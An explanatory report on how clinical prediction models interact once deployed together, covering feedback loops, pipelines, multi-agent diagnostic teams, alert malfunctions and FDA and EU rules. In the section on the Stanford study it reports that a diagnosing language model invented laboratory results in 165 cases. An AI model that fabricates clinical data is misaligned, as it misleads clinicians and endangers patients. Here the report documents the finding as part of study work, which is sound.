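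Suppose the mortality model is now the only one, and staff give more care when its estimate *q* is higher. Let the share of the 200 patients who die be 0.30 − 0.5*q*. If the model estimates 30%, 15% die. After retraining on that result, it estimates 15%, staff give less care, and 22.5% die. With further retraining, the estimate converges to 20%, where it is correct because 20% of patients die.

That stable estimate is accurate, but 40 patients die under it, compared with 30 when the estimate was twice the actual death rate. If error is measured as the squared difference between estimate and outcome, the optimal estimate is 27.5%, and about 16% of patients then die. This estimate is far too high, but its average error is lower (0.149, against 0.160 for the stable estimate) because fewer patients die under it, and rarer outcomes are easier to predict.

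In this example, a lower error goes with fewer deaths partly by luck. A model could also reduce its error by making some patients' deaths more certain. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), which simulates such effects with breast cancer data, warns that a model deployed to maximize accuracy may prescribe too much or too little care.

Sometimes no stable estimate exists. Suppose staff respond only to an alert, which appears when the estimate is above 20%. An estimate of 30% triggers the alert, staff respond, and 15% of patients die. Retraining on those outcomes lowers the estimate to 15%, so the alert disappears and 30% die. The next retraining raises the estimate to 30% again, which brings back the alert, and the cycle repeats.

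Adding a second model can produce the same instability even where one model would settle. Suppose two models each estimate the share of patients who will die, and staff respond to the sum of the estimates, so the share who die is 0.30 − 0.5(*q*₁ + *q*₂). Both estimates start at 20%, where either model would settle alone, and the hospital retrains both models after each round.

| Round | One model: estimate | One model: deaths | Two models: each estimate | Two models: deaths |
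|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 22.5% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 18.8% | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 20.6% | 10% | 20% |

The two models' estimates go back and forth forever, and each is always wrong by a factor of two. A separate test of either model's retraining schedule would have shown it converging. If the hospital retrains the models in turn, or moves each estimate only halfway to the new figure, both estimates settle at 15%.

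Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove a far more general version. Several predictors of one outcome can reach a stable and optimal state if they update cautiously, but they can become unstable and even chaotic if they update too aggressively.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers the case where each model *i* has its own data, drawn from *D*ⁱ(*θ*¹, …, *θ*ⁿ), which depends on all *n* deployed models. It proves that the mixture of all the versions deployed so far is stable if every model uses a "no-regret" updating method, one that over time does about as well on average as the best fixed choice would have done. The newest versions may keep changing. In the table, the two models' estimates average 15%, the stable value, but neither model ever gives that estimate.

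*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work on models that learn from human input that the models themselves have influenced. These models can converge to a stable point, but some stable points are worse than others.

This theory fits a hospital's own models better than it fits cleared devices. Hospital staff may retrain their models whenever accuracy falls, but the makers of cleared devices can't retrain theirs freely.

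### Predictions that defeat or fulfil themselves

A prediction is self-defeating when acting on it makes the predicted outcome less likely, as in the kidney example. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. If staff give fluids and hydrocortisone in time, the pressure never drops and the correct warning looks like a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate as treatment becomes more effective.

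A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely, usually because staff withhold treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as do others like them. After it is retrained on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. Even if ECMO has improved, the records can't show that it would now help these patients, because none of them received it.

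The error can spread to other models trained on the same records. Even a model built for another purpose would learn that such patients almost never survive, so its agreement with the first model would not be independent evidence.

### Good accuracy alongside harm

Monitoring a model's accuracy may fail to expose a self-fulfilling prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by van Amsterdam and colleagues, illustrates this with a hypothetical model for cancer patients near the end of life. To spare some of them the side effects of radiotherapy, a hospital decides to treat only those the model expects to live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the policy withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit.

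Some invented numbers show the effect on accuracy. Each group has 100 patients, and the table gives the number alive after six months.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumor | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumor | 50 | 30 |
| Area under the curve | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, and the model's area under the curve rises because the gap between the two groups widens. In numerical experiments with ordinary-sized treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the area under the curve by more than 0.1.

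A falling area under the curve can likewise accompany a benefit. Which interpretation is right depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

| Treated before the model | Treated with the model | If the area under the curve rises | If it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
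| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

These rules hold when a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether growth is fast, determines the prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer them as a way to look for past harm from a model that a hospital deployed without a proper evaluation, and don't recommend them for evaluating new models. The rules also assume that only one treatment policy has changed. If the mortality model's area under the curve fell after the hospital deployed the kidney model, applying the last row to the mortality model would credit it with lives that the kidney model saved.

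Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks, is more revealing in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted that 50 patients with fast-growing tumors would survive, but only 30 did. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes didn't affect the outcome. A model that changes outcomes, for better or worse, will therefore normally be poorly calibrated after deployment. If the hospital responded by retraining the radiotherapy model, it would predict 30 survivors and appear accurate by both measures, but the patients would still go without treatment.

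### Evidence from working hospitals

The Vaid study is a simulation, and measurements of one live model reducing another's accuracy are hard to find. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that most studies of how models perform over time have used research or registry data rather than live models. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026) reviewed models in use and found few papers that described continued monitoring (*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*). Evidence from live models mostly supports separate steps of the argument.

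A model can cause outcome feedback only if it changes outcomes. Amusa and colleagues summarize a trial that randomly assigned groups of ward patients and found 35.6% lower mortality with an early-warning system called CONCERN. They also note that deaths among patients with sepsis fell by a relative 17% after the University of California, San Diego introduced a sepsis model called COMPOSER. If COMPOSER caused that fall, a mortality model trained on earlier records would now overstate these patients' risk by about a fifth. For CONCERN, the overstatement would be about 55%.

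Other deployments had no measurable effect. Amusa and colleagues include a trial of a digital early-warning score, introduced to wards in stages, that found no change in mortality, intensive care admissions or length of stay. Mortality models used there would have needed little adjustment as a result.

Even when outcomes improve, the model may not be the cause. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* notes that the evidence on deaths for live sepsis models comes from nonrandomized studies. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* describes a study by Winslow and colleagues in which deaths fell after a deterioration model went live. Deaths also fell among patients the model had not flagged, so staff training or new routines may have been responsible. The cause matters less for feedback than for judging the model,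 because better routines also change the records, and older mortality models would overstate risk either way.

Live models also lose accuracy in the way the theory predicts. *Validation is not enough*, published in 2026, found that two live systems kept nearly the same area under the curve early in deployment, but their calibration had already shifted. We would expect this if the models had changed care, but a change in the mix of patients could have the same effect, so the finding doesn't establish that feedback was the cause.

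A model may also alter its own inputs before any outcome occurs. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) examined BEACON, a live model that predicts circulatory and respiratory failure. The model partly uses how recently staff ordered laboratory tests as a sign of how worried they are, although tests during development had suggested that this effect was minor or absent. If BEACON's warnings prompt staff to order more laboratory tests, those tests could affect its later scores and those of any other model that uses test timing. The study found an association between the model and staff behavior but could not establish that the model caused the behavior.

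### Recording who received which prediction

The simplest remedy is to record each prediction, who saw it and what they did next. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to track everyone affected by a model's predictions.

Suppose staff act on the kidney alert for 100 of the 200 patients and miss it for the other 100. If 15 of the first group and 30 of the second die, the death rates are 15% and 30%, and the overall rate is 22.5%. A mortality model retrained without a record of which alerts staff acted on learns 22.5% for everyone, which is wrong for both groups. With that record, it can learn each group's rate.

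The record doesn't make the two groups comparable, though. Staff may ignore alerts mainly for patients who look well. The death rate among patients whose alerts were ignored would then understate the average patient's risk without treatment. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the data, such as age and blood pressure, but not for a nurse's unrecorded impression of a patient.

Studies disagree about how much a model gains from information about earlier predictions. *Actions Have Consequences* found in a simulation that accuracy could improve dramatically when a model took its own earlier prediction into account. Vaid and colleagues gave their models a marker for patients whose earlier predictions staff had acted on, but the models relied on it too heavily, and performance on later patients fell after retraining.

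Leaving affected patients out of the training data can remove most of the deaths the new model needs to learn from. If the records don't show which warnings staff acted on, the hospital has to leave out everyone the earlier model flagged. At a sensitivity of 90%, that removes nine-tenths of the deaths. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests, as a compromise, keeping outcomes that earlier decisions influenced but giving them less statistical weight.

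The number of possible combinations also doubles with each added model. With ten models, each of which may or may not have influenced a patient's care, there are 1,024 combinations, and most hospitals would have few or no patients for many of them.

### Comparison groups and their ethics

A hospital can get cleaner data by withholding a model's output for some patients. One way is a silent trial, which *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends before launch. Staff don't see the model's output, so it can't influence the outcomes, but the hospital's other models still influence them. A silent trial of the mortality model would record a 15% death rate if staff were already acting on the kidney alert.

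After a model is launched, researchers need a control group to test it without bias. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) used data from a trial at Michigan Medicine that randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to receive check-in phone calls or not. One aim was to find out whether Epic's model predicts readmissions better than LACE, the index the hospital was using. The calls might prevent readmissions, so the unbiased test uses the patients who got no calls.

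Using only those patients wastes much of the data. To have an 80% chance of detecting Epic's advantage, the standard method needed more than 1,000 trial patients, of whom 423 were controls. Chen and colleagues developed a method that also uses the patients who got calls. It estimates what their risk would have been without a call and how much the call changed that risk, and reweights these patients to resemble an untreated group. The method needed only 200 patients, but its reliability depends on how good the estimates are.

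The university's review board treated the trial as quality improvement, so the hospital didn't need patients' consent. One argument for this is that the hospital already made such calls, and randomizing them didn't have to reduce the total. But some control patients might have lost a call they would have received under the usual rules, without being asked.

A hospital could not ethically withhold antibiotics from patients with sepsis to keep its training data clean. Withholding the sepsis alert is easier to defend while nobody knows whether it helps, because doctors would still treat patients as usual. Once good evidence shows that the alert saves lives, withholding it becomes hard to justify, yet highly effective alerts also distort the records most.

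Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues both favor cluster-randomized trials, which give a model to some units or teams and not to others. These trials measure the model's effect on patients directly, so researchers don't have to infer it from the model's accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that the trials can take years, by which time the model or the hospital's practice may have changed. A trial of one alert also withholds only that alert from its control group. To train a mortality model on outcomes that no model had influenced, a hospital would have to withhold all its models from the same patients.

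### Changing when models retrain and predict

Hospitals can also limit feedback through timing. Vaid and colleagues recommend rerunning every relevant model whenever a patient's treatment changes, so that staff don't act on an estimate made before the latest drug or procedure. They consider it risky to deliver predictions in batches every few hours. They also suggest predicting over shorter periods, such as 12 hours instead of three days, to leave less time for another model to interfere. Frequent predictions require new measurements, which cost money, and would add to staff workload if each prediction produced another alert.

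Leaving a model unchanged avoids the harm from retraining, but its accuracy may decline as patients and treatments change. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* concludes that no way of updating models seems to work in every case. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the researchers advise developers to simulate a model's updating plan at each hospital before using it there. The example of the two mortality models suggests that a hospital with several models should simulate their retraining schedules together.

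### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Most mortality models estimate a patient's risk under the care that similar patients received in the past. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that instead estimate the outcome under a particular treatment, an approach called prediction under intervention. In the kidney example, such a model would estimate the same patient's risk of death as 30% without the kidney treatment and 15% with it. Both estimates would stay correct whether the kidney alert was on, off or ignored, as long as the treatment worked as before.

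This approach also addresses the radiotherapy problem. A model that estimated survival with and without radiotherapy would show that patients with fast-growing tumors gain 20 percentage points and those with slow-growing tumors gain nothing. A doctor could then choose patients for radiotherapy by how much they would benefit rather than how long they were likely to live.

The data for these estimates are hard to get, because they must include similar patients who did and didn't get the treatment, ideally from a randomized trial. With ordinary records, researchers have to assume that they have measured everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If a hospital has treated every patient with the kidney warning sign since it began using the alert, its recent records contain no information about the risk without treatment. It would have to use older records or data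 from another hospital, where care may differ in other ways.

A deployed set makes this harder, because its models can change several treatments at once. The estimate of 30% without kidney treatment might depend on patients with sepsis getting antibiotics at the usual time. If a new sepsis model leads to patients getting them two hours earlier, the true risk could fall, even though the mortality model specifies the kidney treatment correctly. To keep the estimate valid, the mortality model's developers would have to specify every treatment that affects the patient's risk of death and that another model might change.

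## Models that take other models' output as input

In a pipeline, one model's output is another model's input. For example, a formula that estimates kidney function from a blood test can feed another that estimates the risk of heart disease. Engineers call the first model "upstream" and the second "downstream". Unlike outcome feedback, which works through patients, a pipeline works through data, so a change to the upstream model can alter the downstream output immediately, with no change in the patient or in anyone's care.

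### How a correction can cause new errors

A downstream model learns from the upstream model's output, including its consistent errors. In a hypothetical case, a kidney model always reports half of a patient's true risk of kidney injury. If its maker corrects this, a downstream model trained on the old output will receive risk values twice as high as those it learned from.

| Patients | True risk | Score before the correction | Score after it |
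|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 300 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 40% | 20% | 40% |

A second model learned from the old scores to select patients at 20% or above for closer monitoring. Before the correction, it selects 100 patients, of whom 40 develop a kidney injury. Afterwards, it selects 400, of whom 100 do. It catches more injuries, but its positive predictive value falls from 40% to 25%, and the ward has four times as many patients to monitor. The kidney model is now more accurate, and nobody has changed the second model. Retraining the second model would raise its cut-off to 40% and bring back the original 100 patients.

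*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers, warns that a model probably adapts to a badly calibrated input, so silently correcting that input has sudden effects. It also describes "correction cascades", in which engineers adapt an existing model to a slightly different problem by adding a small model that adjusts its output, then later add another on top. This can lead to a deadlock, where improving any one of the models makes the whole system worse. One protection is to keep a frozen copy of the upstream output until someone has checked the new version, but the copy can go out of date, and someone has to maintain both versions.

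### Improvements that retraining can't rescue

Improving an upstream model sometimes makes the downstream model worse, even after the downstream model is retrained. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls this a self-defeating improvement. Suppose an upstream model looks for pneumonia on 1,000 chest X-rays. It gives the pneumonia label to 100 patients who have pneumonia and to 20 who instead have fluid in the lungs from heart failure. A downstream model uses that label, its only information about the X-ray, to predict who will need oxygen. If all 120 patients need oxygen and nobody else does, the downstream model can be right every time.

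The maker then removes the 20 errors. The upstream model is now perfect at its own task, but the downstream model can no longer distinguish the 20 heart failure patients from the 880 who need no oxygen. Retraining the downstream model doesn't help because its input no longer contains that information. A separate label for fluid in the lungs would solve the problem, but the upstream maker would have to know that someone needed it.

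Wu and colleagues identify several other causes:

- The upstream model improves on cases that matter little to the downstream model and gets worse on those that matter more.
- The downstream model is too simple to use the better input, or has too few training examples to learn how.
- Two upstream models made errors that cancelled out, and correcting one of them removes the balance.
- The improved model now makes the same predictions as another upstream model, so the downstream model loses a second opinion.

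They demonstrated the effect with software for self-driving cars. An upstream model estimated depth from a pair of camera images, and downstream models used its estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers improved the depth model and retrained the detectors. The table shows results for one of the two detector designs they tried. Detection scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

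| | Old depth model | New depth model | Perfect depth data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the depth model | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Car detection | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Pedestrian detection | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrian detection, trained on nearby pedestrians only | 30.5 | 34.2 | 55.2 |

The new depth model was better at close range and worse at long range, and most cars were far away. The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 meters, where the new model was better. The researchers traced the loss to the detector's training data, which included distant pedestrians whose shapes had become noisier. When they left out those pedestrians, the new depth model beat the old one, but its score of 34.2 only matched what the old pair had achieved with the full training data. With the other detector design, the same change did produce a gain, from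 43.0 to 46.1.

Perfect depth data raised every score by a wide margin, so upstream accuracy does help. The harm came from a partial improvement that moved the errors to places where the detectors were more sensitive to them.

Changes that are safe separately can also fail as a batch. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects fake medical images and repeatedly revises its own instructions. In one round it adopted seven changes that were each safe alone. Together they reversed its balance of errors, so that it recognized 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten more rounds did not fix this.

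Other upstream changes barely affect the downstream result. A 2021 revision of a widely used formula for estimating kidney function leaves out race. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* applied the old and new versions to 21,617 adults in Amsterdam and entered the results into a heart-risk score. The risk estimates were virtually identical. The same change had a larger effect on diagnosis in *When equations disagree*, where up to 29% of patients no longer met the criteria for chronic kidney disease. One likely reason is that diagnosis depends on a cut-off, so a small change in the estimate can change the diagnosis for anyone close to it.

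### A diagnostic team built from the best parts

The most direct medical test of whether good parts make a good pipeline comes from Stanford. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, used the records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. All had appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis or an inflamed gallbladder. The researchers divided diagnosis into three tasks:

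1. Gathering information, by requesting physical examinations, laboratory tests and scans.
2. Interpreting laboratory values, by labelling each one high, normal or low.
3. Diagnosing, by ranking the possible diseases.

Eight language models first each did all three tasks alone on 1,190 of the cases. The researchers combined the top scorer for each task into a team they called Best of Breed, in which GPT-4o gathered, GPT-4.1 interpreted and Gemini 2.0 Flash diagnosed. They then compared this team with 25 other teams and the eight single models on another 1,190 cases.

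Best of Breed labelled 85.5% of laboratory values correctly, better than about three-quarters of the other teams. The paper's abstract calls this "information accuracy", but it doesn't measure whether the team ordered the right tests. Best of Breed's first-ranked diagnosis was correct in 67.7% of cases, and 23 of the 25 other teams did better. The best team reached 77.4% with Gemini 2.0 Flash gathering and interpreting and GPT-4o diagnosing, almost the reverse of the roles in Best of Breed.

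Some of the other teams differed from Best of Breed in one part only. In each case the replacement had a lower score for its task than the model it replaced:

| Change to Best of Breed | Score for that task, original and replacement | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet gathers | 0.107, 0.097 | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 gathers | 0.107, 0.088 | 72.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet interprets | 85.4%, 83.9% | 67.4% |
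| Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnoses | 78.0%, 75.1% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.3 diagnoses | 78.0%, 75.0% | 71.9% |

Four of the five replacements improved the team.

### Why the best parts did badly

Much of the problem came from how the researchers scored information gathering. A model's score was the share of guideline-recommended test types it covered, divided by the number of tests it ordered, so a model could score well by ordering very few tests. In the Best of Breed team, GPT-4o requested an average of 1.7 laboratory tests per patient and covered 46% of the recommended types. The model that gathered information for the best team requested about four and covered 71%. All seven teams in which GPT-4o gathered information scored between 67% and 72%. Across all the systems, the gathering score did not measurably correlate with correct diagnosis.

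The diagnosis score had a different weakness. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 78% while working alone, when it could request more tests as needed. In the team, the gatherer decided when to stop, and the diagnosing model could not request more. It tried to order tests anyway in 165 of the 1,190 cases and made up test results equally often, while the best team made up results in 5 cases. The best team was right and Best of Breed was wrong in 174 cases, of which 81 involved invented results and 63 involved too little information.

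Four of the teams allow a rough estimate of how much was due to the combination itself:

| | GPT-4o diagnoses | Gemini 2.0 Flash diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash gathers | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4o gathers | 71.0% | 67.7% |

Compared with the top-left team, changing only the gatherer lowers accuracy by about 6 points, and changing only the diagnosing model lowers it by a little over 1. Changing both lowers it by almost 10, which leaves about 2 points for the interaction. This estimate is uncertain because the four teams also differed in which model interpreted the laboratory values, and that choice alone changed accuracy by up to 1.7 points in other teams. On these figures, most of the loss came from the gatherer, which did badly with either diagnosing model and whose own test had not revealed the problem.

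Bedi and colleagues put more weight on incompatibility, suggesting that models from different families lose information when they pass work to each other. Teams of three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for teams that used one model throughout, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Four of the six teams with three different models also used GPT-4o as the gatherer. An all-GPT-4o team reached only 71.0%, so the choice of gatherer could explain much of the difference.

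The study covered four diseases at one hospital and used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may invent fewer test results, and a pipeline that lets the diagnosing model send a request back might avoid the problem. Still, more recent work also finds that a system's performance is hard to predict from its parts. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) tested recent frontier models and found that dividing the work among agents improved results in some cases and worsened them in others. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026), which covered tasks including general question answering and mathematics, found that the strength of individual models did not reliably predict which combination would do best.

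### When a group of agents does better than one

In the Stanford study, teams beat single models in 52.9% of pairwise comparisons of diagnostic accuracy, which is close to even, so the results don't show that one model is better than several. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Mount Sinai in New York, found a large advantage for a group of agents. The researchers gave language models batches of 5 to 80 small tasks, such as finding a research abstract, extracting a detail from a discharge note or calculating a dose. In one arrangement, a single agent received the whole batch. In the other, a controlling program called an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker agent and collected the answers.

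| | 5 tasks | 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, four models pooled | 73.1% | 16.6% |
| Orchestrated agents, four models pooled | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| One agent, GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 33.9% |
| Orchestrated agents, GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 91.4% |

This result is compatible with Stanford's because no Mount Sinai worker used another's answer, so a wrong dose calculation could not affect the search for an abstract. Each worker also had a short prompt about one task, while the single agent handled up to 80 unrelated tasks in one growing conversation. The study therefore supports separating independent tasks, but doesn't test what happens when one agent depends on another. According to the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, 45% of clinical multi-agent studies use sequential pipelines like Stanford's, and 36% use a supervisor that delegates tasks and combines the results.

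The Mount Sinai models were also small or old (the others were GPT-4.1-nano, Llama 2 70B and Qwen3 8B), and stronger ones might cope better with a full batch. Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care* says that the gains are not automatic, and that an orchestrator can log which tool each worker called and what it returned, which makes errors easier to trace.

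Comparisons of this kind often change several things at once. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that a group of agents may do better simply because it uses more computation. Extra computation can't explain the result for GPT-4.1-mini at 80 tasks, where the single agent processed 3.9 million tokens (short pieces of text) and the group only 60,000. *ClinicalAgents* (2026) also tried to rule out this explanation, using the newer GPT-5.2. Its group of agents scored 0.51, compared with 0.46 for a simpler pipeline that ran seven times and took a majority vote. The group used about a fifth as many tokens as the pipeline. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, however, cites a benchmark in which clinical agents used 10 to 100 times as many tokens and gained between 0.5% and 8.9% in accuracy, none of it statistically significant.

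### Alerts that stop without anyone noticing

Pipelines also fail in much simpler software. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital involving amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The alert prompted clinicians to order a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had no recent test. In November 2009, the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, which kept looking for 40.

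The failure was hard to see. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but they weren't due for an alert until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell gradually as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013, one of the researchers happened to demonstrate the alert on test patients, and it didn't appear. The hospital fixed the alert the next day. The researchers estimate that 9,774 alerts had failed to appear, though one patient could account for several.

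A second case at the same hospital is closer to a pipeline of models. An alert recommended drugs such as aspirin for patients with coronary artery disease who weren't already taking one. It relied on a separate service to identify the drugs in that class. After a server restart, the service began reporting that the class contained no drugs, so the alert appeared even for patients already on treatment. Over 19 days it appeared 94,343 times, compared with an expected 24,751. Users complained about the extra alerts almost immediately, but finding the cause took weeks. Staff would have had little reason to notice if the fault had instead stopped alerts from appearing.

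The alert's own logic was not at fault in either case. On any day of the malfunction, it would have passed a test that used the original codes and a working drug service.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 hospital information officers, and 27 had seen at least one malfunction. Eighteen had seen one linked to changed codes or data fields, and 10 had seen one linked to an upgrade of another clinical system. The respondents volunteered through a mailing list, so we can't estimate a national rate from these figures. But *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports similar patterns across several organizations and record systems.

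Hospital staff can't warn the users of a model's output if they don't know who the users are. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumer" for a system that uses a model's output without the owner's knowledge. For example, an analyst might find a sepsis score in the record and use it in a bed-planning model without telling the team that runs the sepsis model. Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access to outputs and labelling data sources so that software can trace everything that depends on them.

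### Whether following cascades gives a measurement

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, propose that safety evaluations cover such dependencies. They argue that auditors usually test either a foundation model by itself or a finished application from the outside, and that both approaches can miss the parts in between, such as safety filters, databases, standing instructions and user settings. They use "cascade" to describe how these parts alter each other's inputs and build up a joint effect.

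In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a crisis response, and a moment of stress leads to a formal report. Different companies may control the database, the classifier and the language model, in which case none of them sees the whole sequence. The example is invented, but in the amiodarone case, too, a change in one system caused damage in another.

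The proposal contains no experiment and no formula for the size of a cascade. Its claim that components can amplify, dampen or cancel each other's effects is compatible with almost any result, so a hospital can't use it to decide which pipeline to worry about. The proposal does suggest further research, including tracking data through the points where components meet and evaluating a system in different configurations.

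The first suggestion, tracking data, shows where one part depends on another. At Brigham and Women's, a list of every rule that used the old amiodarone code could have prevented the failure without any measurement of accuracy. For the Stanford team, the same kind of list would have shown only that diagnosis depended on information gathering, which the researchers already knew. They had to run the team with different parts, as the second suggestion recommends, to learn that it would lose almost 10 points.

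## What the rules ask about combinations

The main American and European rules require or advise makers to examine some combinations of models. None clearly requires anyone to test the mix of products that a hospital has assembled from different companies.

| Rule or guidance | Date | Combination it covers | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, products with several functions | July 2020 | Functions inside one product | The maker |
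| FDA, interoperable devices | September 2017 | Products that exchange data | Each maker, for its own product |
| FDA, clinical decision support | January 2026 | None (it sorts software into devices and non-devices) | The maker |
| FDA, human factors | May 2026 | One device and its users | The maker |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 22 | In application since May 2021 | Devices that someone markets together | Whoever combines them |
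| EU AI Act | Adopted in 2024, applies to medical devices later | An AI system and others it interacts with, "where relevant" | Mainly the maker |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | September 2025 | None among its seven elements | The hospital |

The FDA documents are recommendations, and a maker can satisfy the law in another way.

### Functions inside one product

The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) covers products that combine a function the agency reviews with one it doesn't. A program might analyse a patient's data, which needs clearance, and display trends, which doesn't. The maker should work out whether the trend display could affect the analysis. If the effect could be harmful, the maker should test for it and describe it in the application.

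The FDA suggests looking for such effects by asking whether one function supplies data for a critical calculation in the other, and whether the two share memory, a processor or a screen. A hospital would ask similar questions about two separate models, but the shared resources here are parts of a computer. The FDA's list only gives examples, so a maker could also ask whether both functions interrupt the same nurse.

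A product can include parts from other companies. In one of the agency's examples, an app that looks for skin cancer depends on a smartphone's camera. Its maker chose to build the product around the phone and has to show that the camera's pictures are good enough. But if a clinic installs a second company's app on the same phone, the guidance doesn't require either company to study the two apps together.

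The FDA does not intend to assess an unreviewed function that could not harm the reviewed one. A cleared product can therefore contain software that the agency never examined, and the public summary should make this clear. If the maker later changes the unreviewed function, it should check again for effects on the reviewed one. A harmful effect may require a new application.

### Products that exchange data

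Of the four American documents, the FDA's *Design Considerations and Pre-market Submission Recommendations for Interoperable Medical Devices* (2017) comes closest to addressing a hospital's own mix of products. It covers devices that exchange and use information with other products, whoever makes them. One danger is that a device sends a patient's weight in kilograms and the receiving device reads it as pounds.

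A maker whose device works only with certain other products can test it with those. If the device is meant to work with many, the maker can test it against the specification of its data connection and with a few representative products. The FDA also wants makers to check that foreseeable interactions don't make other systems on the network malfunction.

Each maker still examines the combination only from the side of its own product. If five companies each test with representative partners, perhaps nobody will have tested together the five products that a particular hospital connects. The agency partly recognizes this. It describes the risk as shared among makers, health care facilities and others, and expects a maker to specify which safeguards the installer has to put in place. It also holds system integrators, who join products into a larger system, responsible for the safe operation of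 what they build.

A hospital that connects products itself is arguably an integrator, but the guidance is written for makers and includes no procedure for hospitals. However, the FDA advises makers to consider writing test scenarios that users can run to check that a device still works safely inside the larger system. A hospital could ask for these scenarios before it buys a device.

The guidance applies only where products exchange data, so it does not cover a sepsis alert and a fall alert that can compete for one nurse without any electronic connection. Triage devices do send data to a shared reading list, and their makers can show that each flag arrives correctly. But in the simulated queue of brain scans, correct flags for two conditions would still delay patients with a third.

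### Decision support outside FDA review

The agency revised its policy on decision support twice in January 2026. The current text, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29 and replaces a version issued on January 6. It explains when the law excludes such software from the definition of a medical device. All four of these conditions must hold:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as a heart tracing.
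2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgment.
4. The professional can review the basis for the recommendation independently and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software for urgent decisions fails the last condition because the user is unlikely to have time for an independent review. For example, a program that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours remains a device that the FDA oversees. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a similar program that predicts longer-term risk from ordinary clinical data.

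The conditions apply to one software function at a time, but they also affect pipelines. Results from a legally marketed device generally count as medical information when someone uses them as the label intends. The FDA's examples include a summary of image-reading software's findings, such as the number of places it marked on a scan. A second program could take that summary and list options for follow-up without being a device itself. The FDA would then have reviewed the image-reading software but not the second program.

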